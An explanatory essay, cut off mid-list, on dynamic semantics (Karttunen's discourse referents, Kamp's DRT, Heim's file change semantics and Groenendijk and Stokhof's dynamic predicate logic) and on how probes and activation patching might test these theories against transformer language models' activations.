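# Formal theories of discourse meaning as hypotheses about the internal states of language models

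## What is discourse meaning, and how can we look for it inside a language model?

Discourse meaning is what a text conveys as a whole, beyond what its sentences convey individually. Much of it depends on pronouns. In "A farmer owns a donkey. He feeds it", readers take "he" to be the farmer and "it" to be the donkey, though the text doesn't specify which farmer or which donkey. But in "He does not own a donkey. It is grey", "it" cannot refer to a donkey, even though the word "donkey" comes right before the pronoun.

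Since the early 1980s, linguists and logicians have written exact theories of what a reader must keep track of to understand such links. Researchers now ask whether these theories, though written for another purpose, also describe what goes on inside language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time.

### Why the truth conditions of single sentences fall short

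The older approach in formal semantics gives each sentence its truth conditions, a specification of how the world has to be for the sentence to be true. "A farmer owns a donkey" is true if there is at least one farmer x and one donkey y such that x owns y. Logicians write this with the symbol ∃, "there is":

∃x∃y(farmer(x) ∧ donkey(y) ∧ owns(x,y))

"He feeds it" comes out as feeds(x,y). Joining the two sentences with "and" gives:

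∃x∃y(farmer(x) ∧ donkey(y) ∧ owns(x,y)) ∧ feeds(x,y)

The last x and y lie outside the brackets that ∃ governs, so they refer to no particular individuals, and the formula doesn't mean that the donkey is fed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) illustrates the same failure with "Mary met a student yesterday. He needed help". A semanticist who keeps classical logic has to interpret the whole text at once, which is odd because readers understand the first sentence before they reach the second.

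Leaving the brackets open until the text ends also gives wrong results, as Kamp, van Genabith and Reyle show in *Discourse Representation Theory*. "Exactly one delegate arrived. She registered" rules out a second arrival. If the brackets stay open, it means the same as "Exactly one delegate arrived and registered", which could be true even if five more delegates arrived and did not register.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) argues against another way out, which is to treat "a donkey" as something like a name, so that "it" refers to the same animal. "Pedro doesn't own a donkey" means that Pedro owns none. If "a donkey" named some donkey, the sentence would instead mean that there is a donkey Pedro doesn't own.

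Truth conditions could explain the broken link in "He does not own a donkey. It is grey", since the first sentence leaves no donkey for "it" to refer to, but they cannot explain every such failure. "A delegate arrived" and "It is not the case that every delegate failed to arrive" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so both guarantee that there is a delegate. Yet, as Kamp and colleagues point out, "She registered" can follow the first sentence but not the second. So besides its truth conditions, a sentence also contributes to a text by affecting which entities are available for later pronouns.

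### Karttunen's text-reading machine

The linguist Lauri Karttunen identified this contribution a decade before the formal theories appeared. In *Discourse Referents* (1969), he imagined a machine that reads a text and stores its content so that it can answer questions later. At a minimum, the machine has to keep a record for every individual in the text (people, objects, events) and add whatever the text says about that individual. Proper names are fairly easy to handle, because the machine can create a record when a name first appears and return to it when the name recurs. Indefinite phrases such as "a car" are harder, because only some of them require a record. "Bill has a car" requires a record for the car, but "Bill doesn't have a car" and "Bill is not a linguist" require none for a car or a linguist, because neither sentence introduces one that a coherent text could go on to discuss.

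Karttunen calls what the machine records a *discourse referent*. An indefinite phrase establishes a discourse referent exactly when a later pronoun or definite phrase ("it", "the car") can refer back to it. It doesn't matter whether anything real corresponds to the referent. After "Bill saw a unicorn", the text can go on to mention the unicorn's gold mane, but after "Bill didn't see a unicorn" it can't, and the same pattern holds for cars. Karttunen took this to show that discourse reference is a question about language, which linguists can study without first settling what exists.

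It would be convenient if the machine could just check for "not". It can't, as these cases from Karttunen show:

| Opening | Continuation | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| John managed to find an apartment. | The apartment has a balcony. | Yes |
| John didn't manage to find an apartment. | The apartment has a balcony. | No |
| John failed to find an answer. | It was wrong. | No |
| John didn't fail to find an answer. | The answer was even right. | Yes |
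| Bill didn't realize that he had a dime. | It was in his pocket. | Yes |
| Mary expects to have a baby. | The baby's name is Sue. | No |

Karttunen's rule is that an indefinite sets up a lasting referent when the writer asserts, implies or presupposes the truth of the proposition it belongs to, provided that no quantifier takes scope over the indefinite. So "failed" blocks a referent even without a "not", while "didn't fail" allows one. "Didn't realize" also allows one, because the writer presupposes that the dime exists. "Harvey courts a girl at every convention" may involve a different girl each time, but if the text continues "She is very pretty", it must be the same girl. To apply the rule, the machine needs much more than a list of nouns, because it also needs information about what each verb implies and the scope of each quantifier.

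Records can also be temporary. In "I don't believe that Mary had a baby and named her Sue", "her" refers to the baby, but the writer can't go on to say that the baby has mumps. Karttunen proposed that the machine work from the inside of the sentence outwards. It sets up a provisional record for the baby, uses it to interpret "her", and deletes it on reaching "I don't believe". Some of these short-term referents last longer, as long as the text stays in the same mode. For example, "You must write a letter. It has to go by airmail" is fine, though no letter exists yet. Others come from somebody else's claims. If Bill says he saw a lion, the writer can go on to report Bill's further claims about the lion, and the machine has to keep its record of that lion separate from what the writer presents as true.

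Such examples are harder to use as a test than they look, because most of the bad ones have a second reading on which they are fine. "Bill didn't find a misprint. Can you find it?" is good if the writer has a particular misprint in mind. A reader or language model that accepts a supposedly impossible pronoun may have ignored the negation, or may have found the other reading.

In 1969 Karttunen conceded that the machine was not practical for the time being and studied it in the abstract. Karttunen (1976) republished the paper under the same title, and others soon built on the idea of the file. Irene Heim treated it as a stack of cards. Fraurud (1990), in *Definiteness and the Processing of Noun Phrases in Natural Discourse*, quotes her rule that an indefinite starts a new card and a definite updates an old one. The three theories that matter most here are Heim's file change semantics, Hans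 Kamp's discourse representation theory, and Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's dynamic predicate logic. In all three, a sentence's meaning lies in how it changes the context for the next sentence.

### Tokens, layers and attention

Language models take in text and answer questions about it, but nobody designed them to keep a file. Almost all of them are transformers, a type of neural network, and readers need only a few facts about transformers to follow the search for a file inside one.

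A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a token's vector and adds something to it, and this running total is the token's *residual stream*. Information moves between tokens through *attention*. At the token "it", for example, an attention mechanism assigns a weight to each accessible token, then adds information from those tokens to the vector at "it" in proportion to their weights. The rest of the layer works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a model that generates text turns the vector at the latest token into probabilities for the next token.

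A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while it processes a particular text. Training fixes the model's weights, which are then the same for every text, so they can't include anything about a farmer whom somebody made up a minute ago. If the model has anything like a record of this farmer and this donkey, it must be in the activations.

Transformers differ in the direction of attention. In an *encoder*, attention runs in both directions, so the vector at "donkey" can include information from "He feeds it" later in the text. In a *decoder*, such as the GPT models, attention runs only backwards, so the words after "donkey" don't affect its vector. BART and T5, which were used in some of the early experiments, combine an encoder that processes the input with a decoder that generates the output.

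This difference matters a great deal when looking for Karttunen's file. When the text reports a change in the donkey, an encoder can update the vector at the donkey's first mention. A decoder can't revise earlier vectors, so it has to either store the new information in the vectors of later tokens or leave the pieces where they are and combine them only when they are needed at a later token. Because it can still attend to the earlier tokens, a decoder might never assemble a record of the donkey at all.

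### Probes

A language model's activations are several thousand unlabeled numbers per token, and the most common way to find out what they contain is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text from the activations alone. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) provides a good small example. The texts in the study first list the contents of some beakers, say two units of green liquid in the first and two of red in the second, and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict what was in a beaker *at the end* from the encoder's vectors for the opening description of that beaker. Because the description comes before the instructions, the probe can track changes only if the encoder has included information about later events in the vectors for the earlier words.

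With T5, the probe got 75.5% of the beakers exactly right. That figure alone would be weak evidence that the model tracks anything, because the same kind of probe got 64.9% on an untrained network with random weights, and guessing that every beaker ends up as it started would have got 62.7%. Presumably the random network still passes along the words of the description, and the probe can do a fair amount with those. The trained model does have a real advantage, which is clearer when the probe has to get every beaker in a text right at once. It did so for 14.3% of texts with T5, against 0.4% with the random network.

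Even with better controls, a successful probe shows only that information can be extracted from the model's activations, not that the model uses it. The probe is a separate tool that can detect any pattern correlated with the property in question, including patterns that no later layer uses. One could probably train a probe to recover the number of words in "A farmer owns a donkey", but nobody would conclude that the model uses the word count to work out what "it" means. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see how the model's output changes.

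### Activation patching

One way to interfere is *activation patching*, in which researchers run the model on two texts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues did this with the beakers too. They used two texts that began with the same description. In the first text, the first beaker was then drained, and in the other, the second was. The researchers kept the encoder's output for the first text but replaced the vectors for the description of the second beaker with those from the other text. The combined vectors matched no text that the model had processed. If the vectors hold the contents of the beakers, the combination should represent a situation in which both are empty, and the decoder should stop generating instructions to pour from, drain or mix either.

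With T5, 75.4% of the instructions generated after the patch made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unpatched texts. This is much stronger evidence than a probe score, because the patch changed the model's output in a direction the researchers had predicted.

The experiment still leaves some doubt about what the patched vectors represent. They might represent "this beaker is empty", or something cruder, such as "an instruction has just dealt with this beaker", and either could make the decoder less likely to use that beaker again. The design also depends on the encoder. In a decoder-only model, the vectors for the opening description would be identical in both runs, because the draining is described later, and swapping them would have no effect. Researchers who work with GPT-style models have to patch somewhere else, and need some idea of where.

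### Using a theory to direct the search

Both methods need a hypothesis first, to supply labels for training a probe and a predicted outcome for a patch. Researchers in this field propose getting both from a theory of discourse meaning. Li and colleagues argue that the search for encodings of entities and situations must begin with a formal framework for representing them, and they choose dynamic semantics, the family to which the three theories belong. Andreas made the same point in a talk with the same title as the paper, using a slide headed "Language models as file cards" and a reference to Heim.

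Discourse theories draw distinctions that people running experiments on neural networks might not otherwise think of. The two delegate sentences, "A delegate arrived" and "It is not the case that every delegate failed to arrive", establish the same facts, but on a discourse theory they lead to different states because only the first adds a discourse referent. A model that stored only the facts a text establishes should be in the same state after either sentence. To test which description fits a model, one could train a probe to detect an available referent in many other kinds of sentence and try it on this pair. One could then patch the activations the probe responds to and check whether "She registered" becomes a more likely continuation.

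A model's behaviour can provide a first check before we examine its internal states. *Entity tracking in pre-trained language models* (Schuster, 2022) describes English test sentences for GPT-2 and GPT-3 that contrast "Arthur owns a dog" with "Arthur doesn't own a dog". Schuster's earlier talk, *Discourse entity tracking in neural language models (and humans)*, credits Karttunen with inspiring an experiment that both people and models can take.

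It is less clear how much a result would count for or against the theories themselves. Discourse representation theory claims that a hearer builds a mental representation and extends it with each sentence, but dynamic semantics in general makes no claim about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the general framework doesn't specify what its information states are, and that it leaves empirical predictions to particular theories within it. So if a model had no trace of a file, that could count against the hypothesis that its activations contain Kamp's structures, but not against the general framework.

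A positive result can be just as hard to interpret. Li and colleagues describe what they found as "roughly analogous to the simplest components of discourse representation theory", and note that their tasks involve no interesting quantification. The first sentence mentions all the beakers, and no "not" ever makes one of them unavailable to a later pronoun. Almost any scheme for tracking facts about objects would predict that the activations encode a beaker's contents. Distinguishing a discourse theory from these schemes takes something like the missing donkey example.

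## How do the three theories represent a discourse?

Discourse representation theory, file change semantics and dynamic predicate logic make nearly the same predictions about which pronouns a text allows, but they differ in what they store as the text goes on. A short text can illustrate the difference: "A farmer owns a donkey. He feeds it. He does not own a horse." In the next sentence, "he" can refer to the farmer and "it" to the donkey, but "it" can't refer to a horse.

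"If a farmer owns a donkey, he feeds it" is harder. Its most natural reading is that every farmer feeds every donkey he owns. So "a donkey" seems to mean "every donkey", though in "A farmer owns a donkey" the same words mean "at least one donkey". Semanticists call sentences like this *donkey sentences*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholastic philosophers discussed them, and Geach reintroduced them into modern philosophy in 1962.

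Checking whether each theory gets the truth conditions right takes some facts. Suppose there is a farm with two farmers, three donkeys and a horse:

- Adam owns the donkeys Dot and Elsa, but feeds only Dot.
- Bert owns the donkey Fritz and the horse Hector, and feeds both.

Logicians call a miniature world like this a *model*, but calling it "the farm" avoids confusion with language models. The three-sentence text is true on the farm because Adam owns Dot, feeds Dot and owns no horse. The donkey sentence is false because Adam owns Elsa but doesn't feed Elsa.

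### Discourse representation theory

Hans Kamp introduced this theory in "A Theory of Truth and Semantic Representation", a paper in the conference volume *Formal Methods in the Study of Language* (Groenendijk, Janssen and Stokhof, eds., 1981). Philosophers and logicians had mostly studied meaning as truth conditions, while psychologists, linguists and AI researchers had studied the representations that people build when they understand language. Kamp wanted one structure, the discourse representation structure (DRS), to serve both approaches. A hearer can build a DRS one sentence at a time, and a logician can compare it with the world to see whether the text is true. Kamp conjectured that the structures people form are at least very similar to DRSs, but added that the theory doesn't depend on this.

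A DRS is a pair ⟨U, Con⟩, where U is a set of discourse referents and Con is a set of conditions on them. A condition can be simple, such as owns(x,y), or it can contain further DRSs. The DRS for the running example grows as follows:

1. Before the text begins, the DRS is empty: [ : ].
2. "A farmer" is an indefinite, so it adds a referent that the DRS doesn't contain yet, x, and the condition farmer(x). This leaves "x owns a donkey" to process.
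3. "A donkey" adds y and donkey(y) in the same way. The result for the first sentence is [x, y : farmer(x), donkey(y), owns(x,y)].
4. In "He feeds it", the pronouns have to pick up existing referents. With x for "he" and y for "it", the sentence adds only the condition feeds(x,y).
5. In "He does not own a horse", "he" is x again. The negation opens a smaller DRS inside the main one, and "a horse" puts its new referent, z, in there.

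Semanticists usually draw the result as a box within a box:

```
+--------------------------------+
| x  y                           |
|--------------------------------|
| farmer(x)                      |
| donkey(y)                      |
| owns(x, y)                     |
| feeds(x, y)                    |
|     +------------------------+ |
|  ¬  | z                      | |
|     |------------------------| |
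|     | horse(z)               | |
|     | owns(x, z)             | |
|     +------------------------+ |
+--------------------------------+
```

Kamp's 1981 rules cover names, pronouns, "a", "every" and "if", but not negation. The fifth step therefore follows the later version in the Stanford Encyclopedia.

The fourth step is incomplete, because the rules so far allow "he" to refer to the donkey. Kamp only requires a "suitable" referent and admits that the wording is deliberately vague. Making it precise would require describing how people use gender, word order and background knowledge to choose an antecedent, which Kamp thought was too complex for the tools of the time. So the theory only lists candidates for each pronoun, and the choice among them has to be made by some other means.

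Kamp's original rules, like those in Kamp and Reyle's 1993 textbook, link each pronoun to its antecedent in the same step that processes the pronoun. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a two-stage method that has since become standard. "He feeds it" first gets its own DRS, [v, w : feeds(v,w)], with v and w marked as still needing antecedents. Merging this DRS with the DRS for the earlier text pools their referents and conditions. The equations v = x and w = y then link the pronouns to the farmer and the donkey.

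### Accessibility

The list of candidates for a pronoun depends on which box the pronoun is in. It can pick up referents from its own box and from any box that is *accessible* to that box. Accessibility is transitive, so if one box is accessible to a second and the second to a third, the first is accessible to the third. The other rules depend on the kind of condition that a box K contains:

- If K contains ¬K′, then K is accessible to K′.
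- If K contains K′ ⇒ K″ ("if K′, then K″"), then K is accessible to K′, and K′ is accessible to K″.
- If K contains K′ ∨ K″ ("K′ or K″"), then K is accessible to both, but neither of them is accessible to the other.
- "Every" works like "if". The box for "farmer who owns a donkey" is accessible to the box for "feeds it".

A pronoun can refer back to something introduced in a box that encloses it or, if the pronoun is in a "then" box, in the matching "if" box. It can't refer back to something introduced in a box nested inside its own. In the running example, the pronoun in "He does not own a horse" can refer back to x from inside the negated box. A pronoun in the next sentence can't refer back to z, because that sentence goes in the outer box and z is in the negated one.

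Kamp points out that "it" can refer to the donkey in "If Pedro likes a woman who owns a donkey he feeds it", but not if "every woman" replaces "a woman". The rules explain the contrast because "every" adds another layer of boxes inside the "if" box. The donkey is in that inner layer, so a pronoun in the "then" box can't refer to it.

A name's referent, however, goes in the outermost box wherever the name occurs, so every pronoun can reach it. Kamp needs this rule to explain "If a woman loves him Pedro courts her", where "him" can refer to Pedro even though the name comes later, in the "then" part.

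"A donkey" adds a referent to the current box, while "every donkey" opens new boxes. Kamp justifies this difference by arguing that a hearer can record the information from an indefinite once and for all. Once the DRS contains a donkey that the farmer owns, nothing the text adds later changes what that record means. A sentence with "every" or "if" is more like a "standing instruction" to check each individual that comes up and, if it meets the first condition, to infer the second. No list of simple facts about particular referents can replace that instruction, so the DRS has to keep it as a unit.

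### Truth in a DRS

A DRS is true on the farm if we can match its referents with individuals there so that all of its conditions hold. The match is an *embedding*, a partial function f from discourse referents to individuals. For the simple conditions, we just look up the facts, so f verifies owns(x,y) if f(x) owns f(y). The complex conditions need definitions of their own:

- f verifies ¬K if there is no way to extend f to the referents of K that verifies K.
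- f verifies K ⇒ K′ if every extension of f that verifies K can itself be extended to verify K′.

A DRS is true if at least one embedding of its outermost referents verifies all its conditions.

On the farm, three embeddings make the first sentence true. They match x and y with Adam and Dot, Adam and Elsa, or Bert and Fritz. "He feeds it" rules out Adam and Elsa. "He does not own a horse" rules out Bert and Fritz, because we can extend that embedding by matching z with Hector, a horse that Bert owns. The embedding with Adam and Dot remains, so the text is true.

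These definitions also explain accessibility. We consider values for z only while checking the negation, and the embedding that verifies the outer box assigns no value to z. If the outer box contained grey(z), there would be no individual to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the limits on pronouns therefore aren't an extra stipulation. A theorist who wants to change them has to change the truth conditions too.

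The donkey sentence gets this DRS:

[ : [x, y : farmer(x), donkey(y), owns(x,y)] ⇒ [ : feeds(x,y)]]

The outer box has no referents, so there is nothing to match at first. The condition requires that every way of verifying the "if" box also verifies the "then" box. The same three pairs as before verify the "if" box, but the pair of Adam and Elsa does not verify the "then" box, so the sentence comes out false on the farm, as it should.

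An indefinite therefore has no quantifying force of its own in this theory. It adds a referent and some conditions, and its force depends on the box it appears in. In the main box, "a donkey" means "at least one donkey", because one successful embedding is enough for truth. In an "if" box, it means "every donkey", because the conditional must hold for every successful embedding of that box.

Not everyone agrees that donkey sentences have these truth conditions, as Kamp acknowledged. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example "Every farmer who owns a tractor uses it to drive to church on Sundays", which most likely means that each farmer uses one of his tractors. On this *weak* reading, "Every farmer who owns a donkey feeds it" is true on the farm, since Adam feeds Dot and Bert feeds Fritz. On the *strong* reading it is false, because Elsa's owner doesn't feed her. Semanticists can write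 a truth definition for either reading, but it isn't entirely clear why universal donkey sentences allow both when "Some farmers who own a donkey beat it" allows only the weak one.

### File change semantics

Irene Heim independently developed a very similar theory in a 1982 dissertation. Partee (2015) credits the dissertation with introducing the idea that a sentence's meaning is its *context change potential*, a function that takes the information state before the sentence and returns the one after it. In Heim's theory, the information state is a file.

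Formally, a file consists of a domain and a satisfaction set. The *domain* is the set of variables that have a card. The *satisfaction set* contains pairs ⟨f, w⟩, where f is an assignment of individuals to variables and w is a possible world, a complete way things could be. A pair belongs to the set if everything on the cards is true in w when each variable stands for the individual f assigns to it. The file must not constrain a variable without a card, so if a pair is in the set, so is every pair that differs from it only in the value of that variable.

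*Dynamic Contexts*, a note on the website of the philosopher Daniel Rothschild, shows how to simplify this. If we delete the values of all variables without a card, the assignments become partial functions, and we can read the domain off them. A file is then just a set of pairs of partial assignments and worlds. *Heim and DPL*, on the same website, restates Heim's update rules in this form. Here c[φ] is the file that results from updating the file c with φ:

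- **Simple statements.** To compute c[R(x,y)], first extend the assignments in c with every possible value for any variable that doesn't have one yet. Then keep the pairs ⟨f, w⟩ for which R holds between f(x) and f(y) in w.
- **Conjunction.** c[φ & ψ] = c[φ][ψ]. Update with φ, then update the result with ψ.
- **Negation.** c[¬φ] contains those pairs ⟨f, w⟩ in c for which no pair ⟨f′, w⟩ in c[φ] has an f′ that agrees with f or extends it.

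Heim treats indefinites, definites and pronouns alike as variables, with no existential quantifier (∃) in the update rules. "A farmer owns a donkey" is represented as farmer(x) & donkey(y) & owns(x,y), and "He feeds it" as feeds(x,y). By themselves, the update rules would let a text open with "He feeds it", which would mean that somebody feeds something.

The *novelty-familiarity condition* prevents this. An indefinite must use a variable that is not yet in the file's domain, and a definite or pronoun must use one that is. If a sentence breaks the condition, the update is undefined, which is different from the sentence being false. Linglib's *Heim (1982)*, a version of the theory written for the proof checker Lean, gives an example of each violation. "He sat down" fails at the start of a text because "he" has no card. "A man walked in. A man sat down" fails if both indefinites use the same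 variable, because the second needs a new card. Heim's account of presupposition also relies on undefined updates.

Heim later extended the condition for definites, requiring the file to entail that the referent fits the description. After "A farmer owns a donkey", for example, the file entails that y is a donkey, so "the donkey" can update the card for y. Köpping (2020) criticizes this requirement and proposes a version of the theory that replaces it with a new uniqueness condition.

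To see a file change, suppose a reader can't yet tell which of two worlds is the real one. In w₁, the facts are those of the farm. In w₂, Adam and Bert have sold their donkeys, and everything else is the same. The file starts with no cards and both worlds:

{⟨no values, w₁⟩, ⟨no values, w₂⟩}

"A farmer owns a donkey" opens cards for x and y. It eliminates w₂, where no farmer owns a donkey, and leaves three pairs that contain w₁, one each for Adam and Dot, Adam and Elsa, and Bert and Fritz. The sentence therefore gives information about the world and also introduces two referents whose identity is still open. "He feeds it" then removes the pair for Adam and Elsa.

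For "He does not own a horse", the negation rule first computes what the file would be if he did own a horse. This temporary file has a third card, z, and only one combination of values, in which x is Bert, y is Fritz and z is Hector. The rule then removes the pair that this combination extends, Bert and Fritz, from the actual file. The temporary file is not used again, so the final file has only two cards, x and y, with Adam and Dot as their values.

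In Heim's theory, a file is true as long as its satisfaction set isn't empty. One suitable farmer is enough to make the set non-empty, which is why "a farmer" means "at least one farmer".

For the donkey sentence, Linglib defines "if φ, then ψ" as ¬(φ & ¬ψ), so the conditional needs no rule of its own. In the file with both worlds, the inner part, "a farmer owns a donkey and does not feed it", leaves one pair, Adam and Elsa in w₁. Negation then removes w₁ from the original file and keeps w₂, where nobody owns a donkey. The resulting file has no cards, so a later "he" can't refer to a farmer from the conditional.

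The two delegate sentences from the last section eliminate the same worlds, but only the first adds a card to the file, so the resulting files differ just in their assignments.

### Dynamic predicate logic

In *Dynamic Predicate Logic*, Groenendijk and Stokhof (1991) wanted a *compositional* theory, rather than better predictions than the earlier theories made. In a compositional theory, the meaning of a text depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. They objected that in Kamp's theory, the DRS for a donkey sentence has no part that corresponds to the phrase "who owns a donkey".

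They keep the formula that failed in the last section, ∃x∃y(farmer(x) ∧ donkey(y) ∧ owns(x,y)) ∧ feeds(x,y), and solve the problem by changing what its symbols mean.

Dynamic predicate logic borrows its notion of meaning from the semantics of programming languages. What a program does can be described by a set of pairs of memory states, each containing a state before the program runs and a state that could result. In dynamic predicate logic, assignments play the role of memory states, and a formula's meaning is a set of pairs ⟨g, h⟩ of an input assignment g and a possible output assignment h. Every assignment gives a value to every variable, whether or not the text has used it.

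In the following clauses, ⟦φ⟧ is the meaning of φ, and k[x]g means that k differs from g at most in the value of x:

- ⟦Px⟧ = {⟨g,h⟩ | h = g, and h(x) is a P}
- ⟦∃xφ⟧ = {⟨g,h⟩ | there is a k such that k[x]g and ⟨k,h⟩ ∈ ⟦φ⟧}
- ⟦φ ∧ ψ⟧ = {⟨g,h⟩ | there is a k such that ⟨g,k⟩ ∈ ⟦φ⟧ and ⟨k,h⟩ ∈ ⟦ψ⟧}
- ⟦¬φ⟧ = {⟨g,h⟩ | h = g, and there is no k such that ⟨h,k⟩ ∈ ⟦φ⟧}
- ⟦φ → ψ⟧ = {⟨g,h⟩ | h = g, and for every k such that ⟨h,k⟩ ∈ ⟦φ⟧, there is a j such that ⟨k,j⟩ ∈ ⟦ψ⟧}

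A simple formula such as Px is a *test*, which returns the input unchanged if it meets the condition and otherwise gives no output. An existential formula ∃xφ resets x to any individual and then processes φ. A conjunction φ ∧ ψ processes φ first and uses its output as the input to ψ. Negation and implication are also tests, as the "h = g" in their clauses shows. A formula is true for an input if that input yields at least one output.

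#### Why an existential binds past its sentence and negation stops it

Take "There is a P. It is Q", or ∃xPx ∧ Qx. The clauses for ∃ and for simple formulas give the meaning of the first part:

⟦∃xPx⟧ = {⟨g,h⟩ | h[x]g, and h(x) is a P}

So the output h already has a P as its value for x. The clause for conjunction hands this output to Qx, which tests it and passes it on unchanged:

⟦∃xPx ∧ Qx⟧ = {⟨g,h⟩ | h[x]g, h(x) is a P, and h(x) is a Q}

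This is also the meaning of ∃x(Px ∧ Qx), where both x's are inside the brackets. The pronoun's variable is outside the quantifier's brackets but still gets its value from the quantifier. Further conjuncts receive the same output, so pronouns in the rest of the text can also get their values from that quantifier.

Now put a negation in front: "There is no P. It is Q", or ¬∃xPx ∧ Qx. To check the negation, we try every value for x and find that none of them is a P. But the clause requires the output to be the same as the input, so x goes back to the value it had before:

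⟦¬∃xPx ∧ Qx⟧ = {⟨g,g⟩ | no k such that k[x]g has a P as k(x), and g(x) is a Q}

The test Qx now applies to g(x), which can be any individual and has nothing to do with the first sentence.

#### The running example on the farm

The third sentence becomes ¬∃z(horse(z) ∧ owns(x,z)). We can choose any input assignment, so let x, y and z all have the value Bert. The table lists the output after each sentence.

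| Sentence | Input assignments (x, y, z) | Output assignments (x, y, z) |
|---|---|---|
| A farmer owns a donkey. | (Bert, Bert, Bert) | (Adam, Dot, Bert), (Adam, Elsa, Bert), (Bert, Fritz, Bert) |
| He feeds it. | (Adam, Dot, Bert), (Adam, Elsa, Bert), (Bert, Fritz, Bert) | (Adam, Dot, Bert), (Bert, Fritz, Bert) |
| He does not own a horse. | (Adam, Dot, Bert), (Bert, Fritz, Bert) | (Adam, Dot, Bert) |

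The first sentence resets x and y, and the other two only filter. There is an output at the end, so the text is true. z keeps its original value, Bert, so if the text went on with "It is grey" and the translation used z for "it", the formula would test whether Bert is grey.

For the donkey sentence, the formula is ∃x∃y(farmer(x) ∧ donkey(y) ∧ owns(x,y)) → feeds(x,y). From the same input, the "if" part has the three outputs in the first row of the table. The implication requires all three to pass the test feeds(x,y), and (Adam, Elsa, Bert) doesn't, so the sentence has no output and is false. If Adam fed Elsa as well, the output would be the same as the input, (Bert, Bert, Bert). The values for x and y are therefore available to "he feeds it" but not to later sentences. This matches Groenendijk and Stokhof's example "If a farmer owns a donkey, he beats it. He hates it", where the pronouns in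 the last sentence can't refer to the farmer and the donkey.

They also prove the general result behind the example, that ∃xφ → ψ has the same meaning as ∀x(φ → ψ), where ∀ means "for every". "A donkey" is translated with the ordinary existential quantifier, and its universal force comes from the clause for implication.

#### Double negation

In classical logic, two negations cancel out. In dynamic predicate logic, ¬¬φ is true for the same inputs as φ, but ¬¬φ is only a test, so it can't set a value for a later pronoun. Linglib's *Groenendijk & Stokhof (1991)*, a companion file in the same library as the Lean version of Heim's theory, verifies this failure of double negation. The same thing happens with boxes and cards, because two negations put a referent inside two nested boxes, and neither negation leaves a card behind.

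Groenendijk and Stokhof think this is right in general, and it explains the contrast between the two sentences about the delegates. But if we analyse "didn't fail" as two negations, it is wrong for one of Karttunen's examples, "John didn't fail to find an answer. The answer was even right". So the basic versions of all three theories share at least one prediction that is sometimes wrong for English. A language model that accepted the answer as a referent would contradict the theories because it handled the English correctly.

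#### Is it the first compositional theory?

Groenendijk and Stokhof write that none of the earlier theories made compositionality its starting point, but that Heim seemed to attach some value to it. *Heim and DPL* calls this description uncharitable, since Heim's 1982 rules already compute the update for a whole sentence from the updates for its parts, as shown above.

The note also adds worlds to dynamic predicate logic, which makes the two theories easier to compare. An information state is then a set of assignment-world pairs, as in Heim's theory, and a formula updates it by replacing each assignment with the outputs the formula allows in the paired world. Two main differences remain. Heim's assignments cover only the variables that have cards, while those of dynamic predicate logic cover all variables, and only dynamic predicate logic has a quantifier that can reset a variable already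 in use.

### What each theory stores

Discourse representation theory is the only one of the three in which the information state keeps some of the text's structure. "He feeds it" and "It is not the case that he does not feed it" introduce no referents and rule out the same possibilities, so they have the same effect on a file and on a set of assignments. Their DRSs differ because the second contains two nested negated boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a DRS is a static object by itself, like a database. The dynamic part of the theory is merging one DRS with another.

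After "He does not own a horse", the DRS therefore still contains z and the condition horse(z), in a box that later pronouns can't reach. In the other two theories, the referent is gone and only the sentence's effect on the possibilities for x and y remains.

The theories also handle the reuse of a variable differently. Suppose the running example continues with "A farmer sleeps" and the translation uses x again. Kamp's rules prevent this, because an indefinite always takes a referent that isn't in the DRS yet. If x were reused anyway, merging would put farmer(x), feeds(x,y) and sleeps(x) in one box, and the text would wrongly be about a single farmer. In file change semantics, reusing x would violate the novelty-familiarity condition, so the update would be undefined.

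Dynamic predicate logic allows the update. The second ∃x gives x a new value, so later uses of "he" translated as x refer to the sleeping farmer. The earlier sentences remain true because they were tested while x still had the first farmer as its value, but no variable has that value any more. Reusing a variable can also stop a formula from entailing itself, as with Px ∧ ∃xQx, where the ∃x in the premise changes the value of x in the conclusion's Px. Groenendijk and Stokhof remark that anyone using the system in practice would choose variables that avoid such cases.

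| | Discourse representation theory | File change semantics | Dynamic predicate logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Discourse referents and conditions, in nested boxes | Pairs of an assignment and a world, with values only for variables that have a card | Assignments with a value for every variable |
| What it discards after "He does not own a horse" | Nothing from the DRS; z stays in the negated box, out of reach | The temporary card for z, and every pair in which x owns a horse | The values it tried for z, and every assignment in which x owns a horse |
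| What happens if a later "it" uses z | The pronoun has no accessible referent under that name | The update is undefined | "It" gets whatever value z had before the negation |
| What happens if a new indefinite reuses x | The construction rules don't allow it; merging would fuse the two individuals | The update is undefined | The new value replaces the old one |

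## What do the theories predict about a model's internal states?

The three theories predict nothing about a language model's activations on their own, because their definitions cover referents, cards, assignments and worlds, not vectors. To test a theory on a model, researchers have to add a *linking assumption*, a statement of which activations should correspond to which of the theory's objects.

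Li and colleagues describe an information state by the value it gives each proposition: true if the proposition holds in every possibility that the text leaves open, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. They explicitly assume that the model encodes this value in the vectors of the words that mention the entity the proposition is about, and that a linear probe can recover it. These assumptions don't come from dynamic semantics, which supplies only the information state. So if the probe fails, the model may have no information state, or it may store the value at other words or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

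Stokhof (2014) argues in *Arguing About Dynamic Meaning* that semanticists can use a formal system as a tool for describing a language, much as physicists use mathematics, and that a successful description doesn't commit them to the existence of anything that corresponds to its concepts. If that is right, the success of assignments in describing English pronouns is no evidence that speakers have assignments in their heads, let alone that transformers have them in their activations.

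### Three strengths of claim

Someone who proposes that a language model "implements" discourse representation theory could mean at least three things:

- The *behavioural claim* is that the model accepts and rejects the same continuations as the theory.
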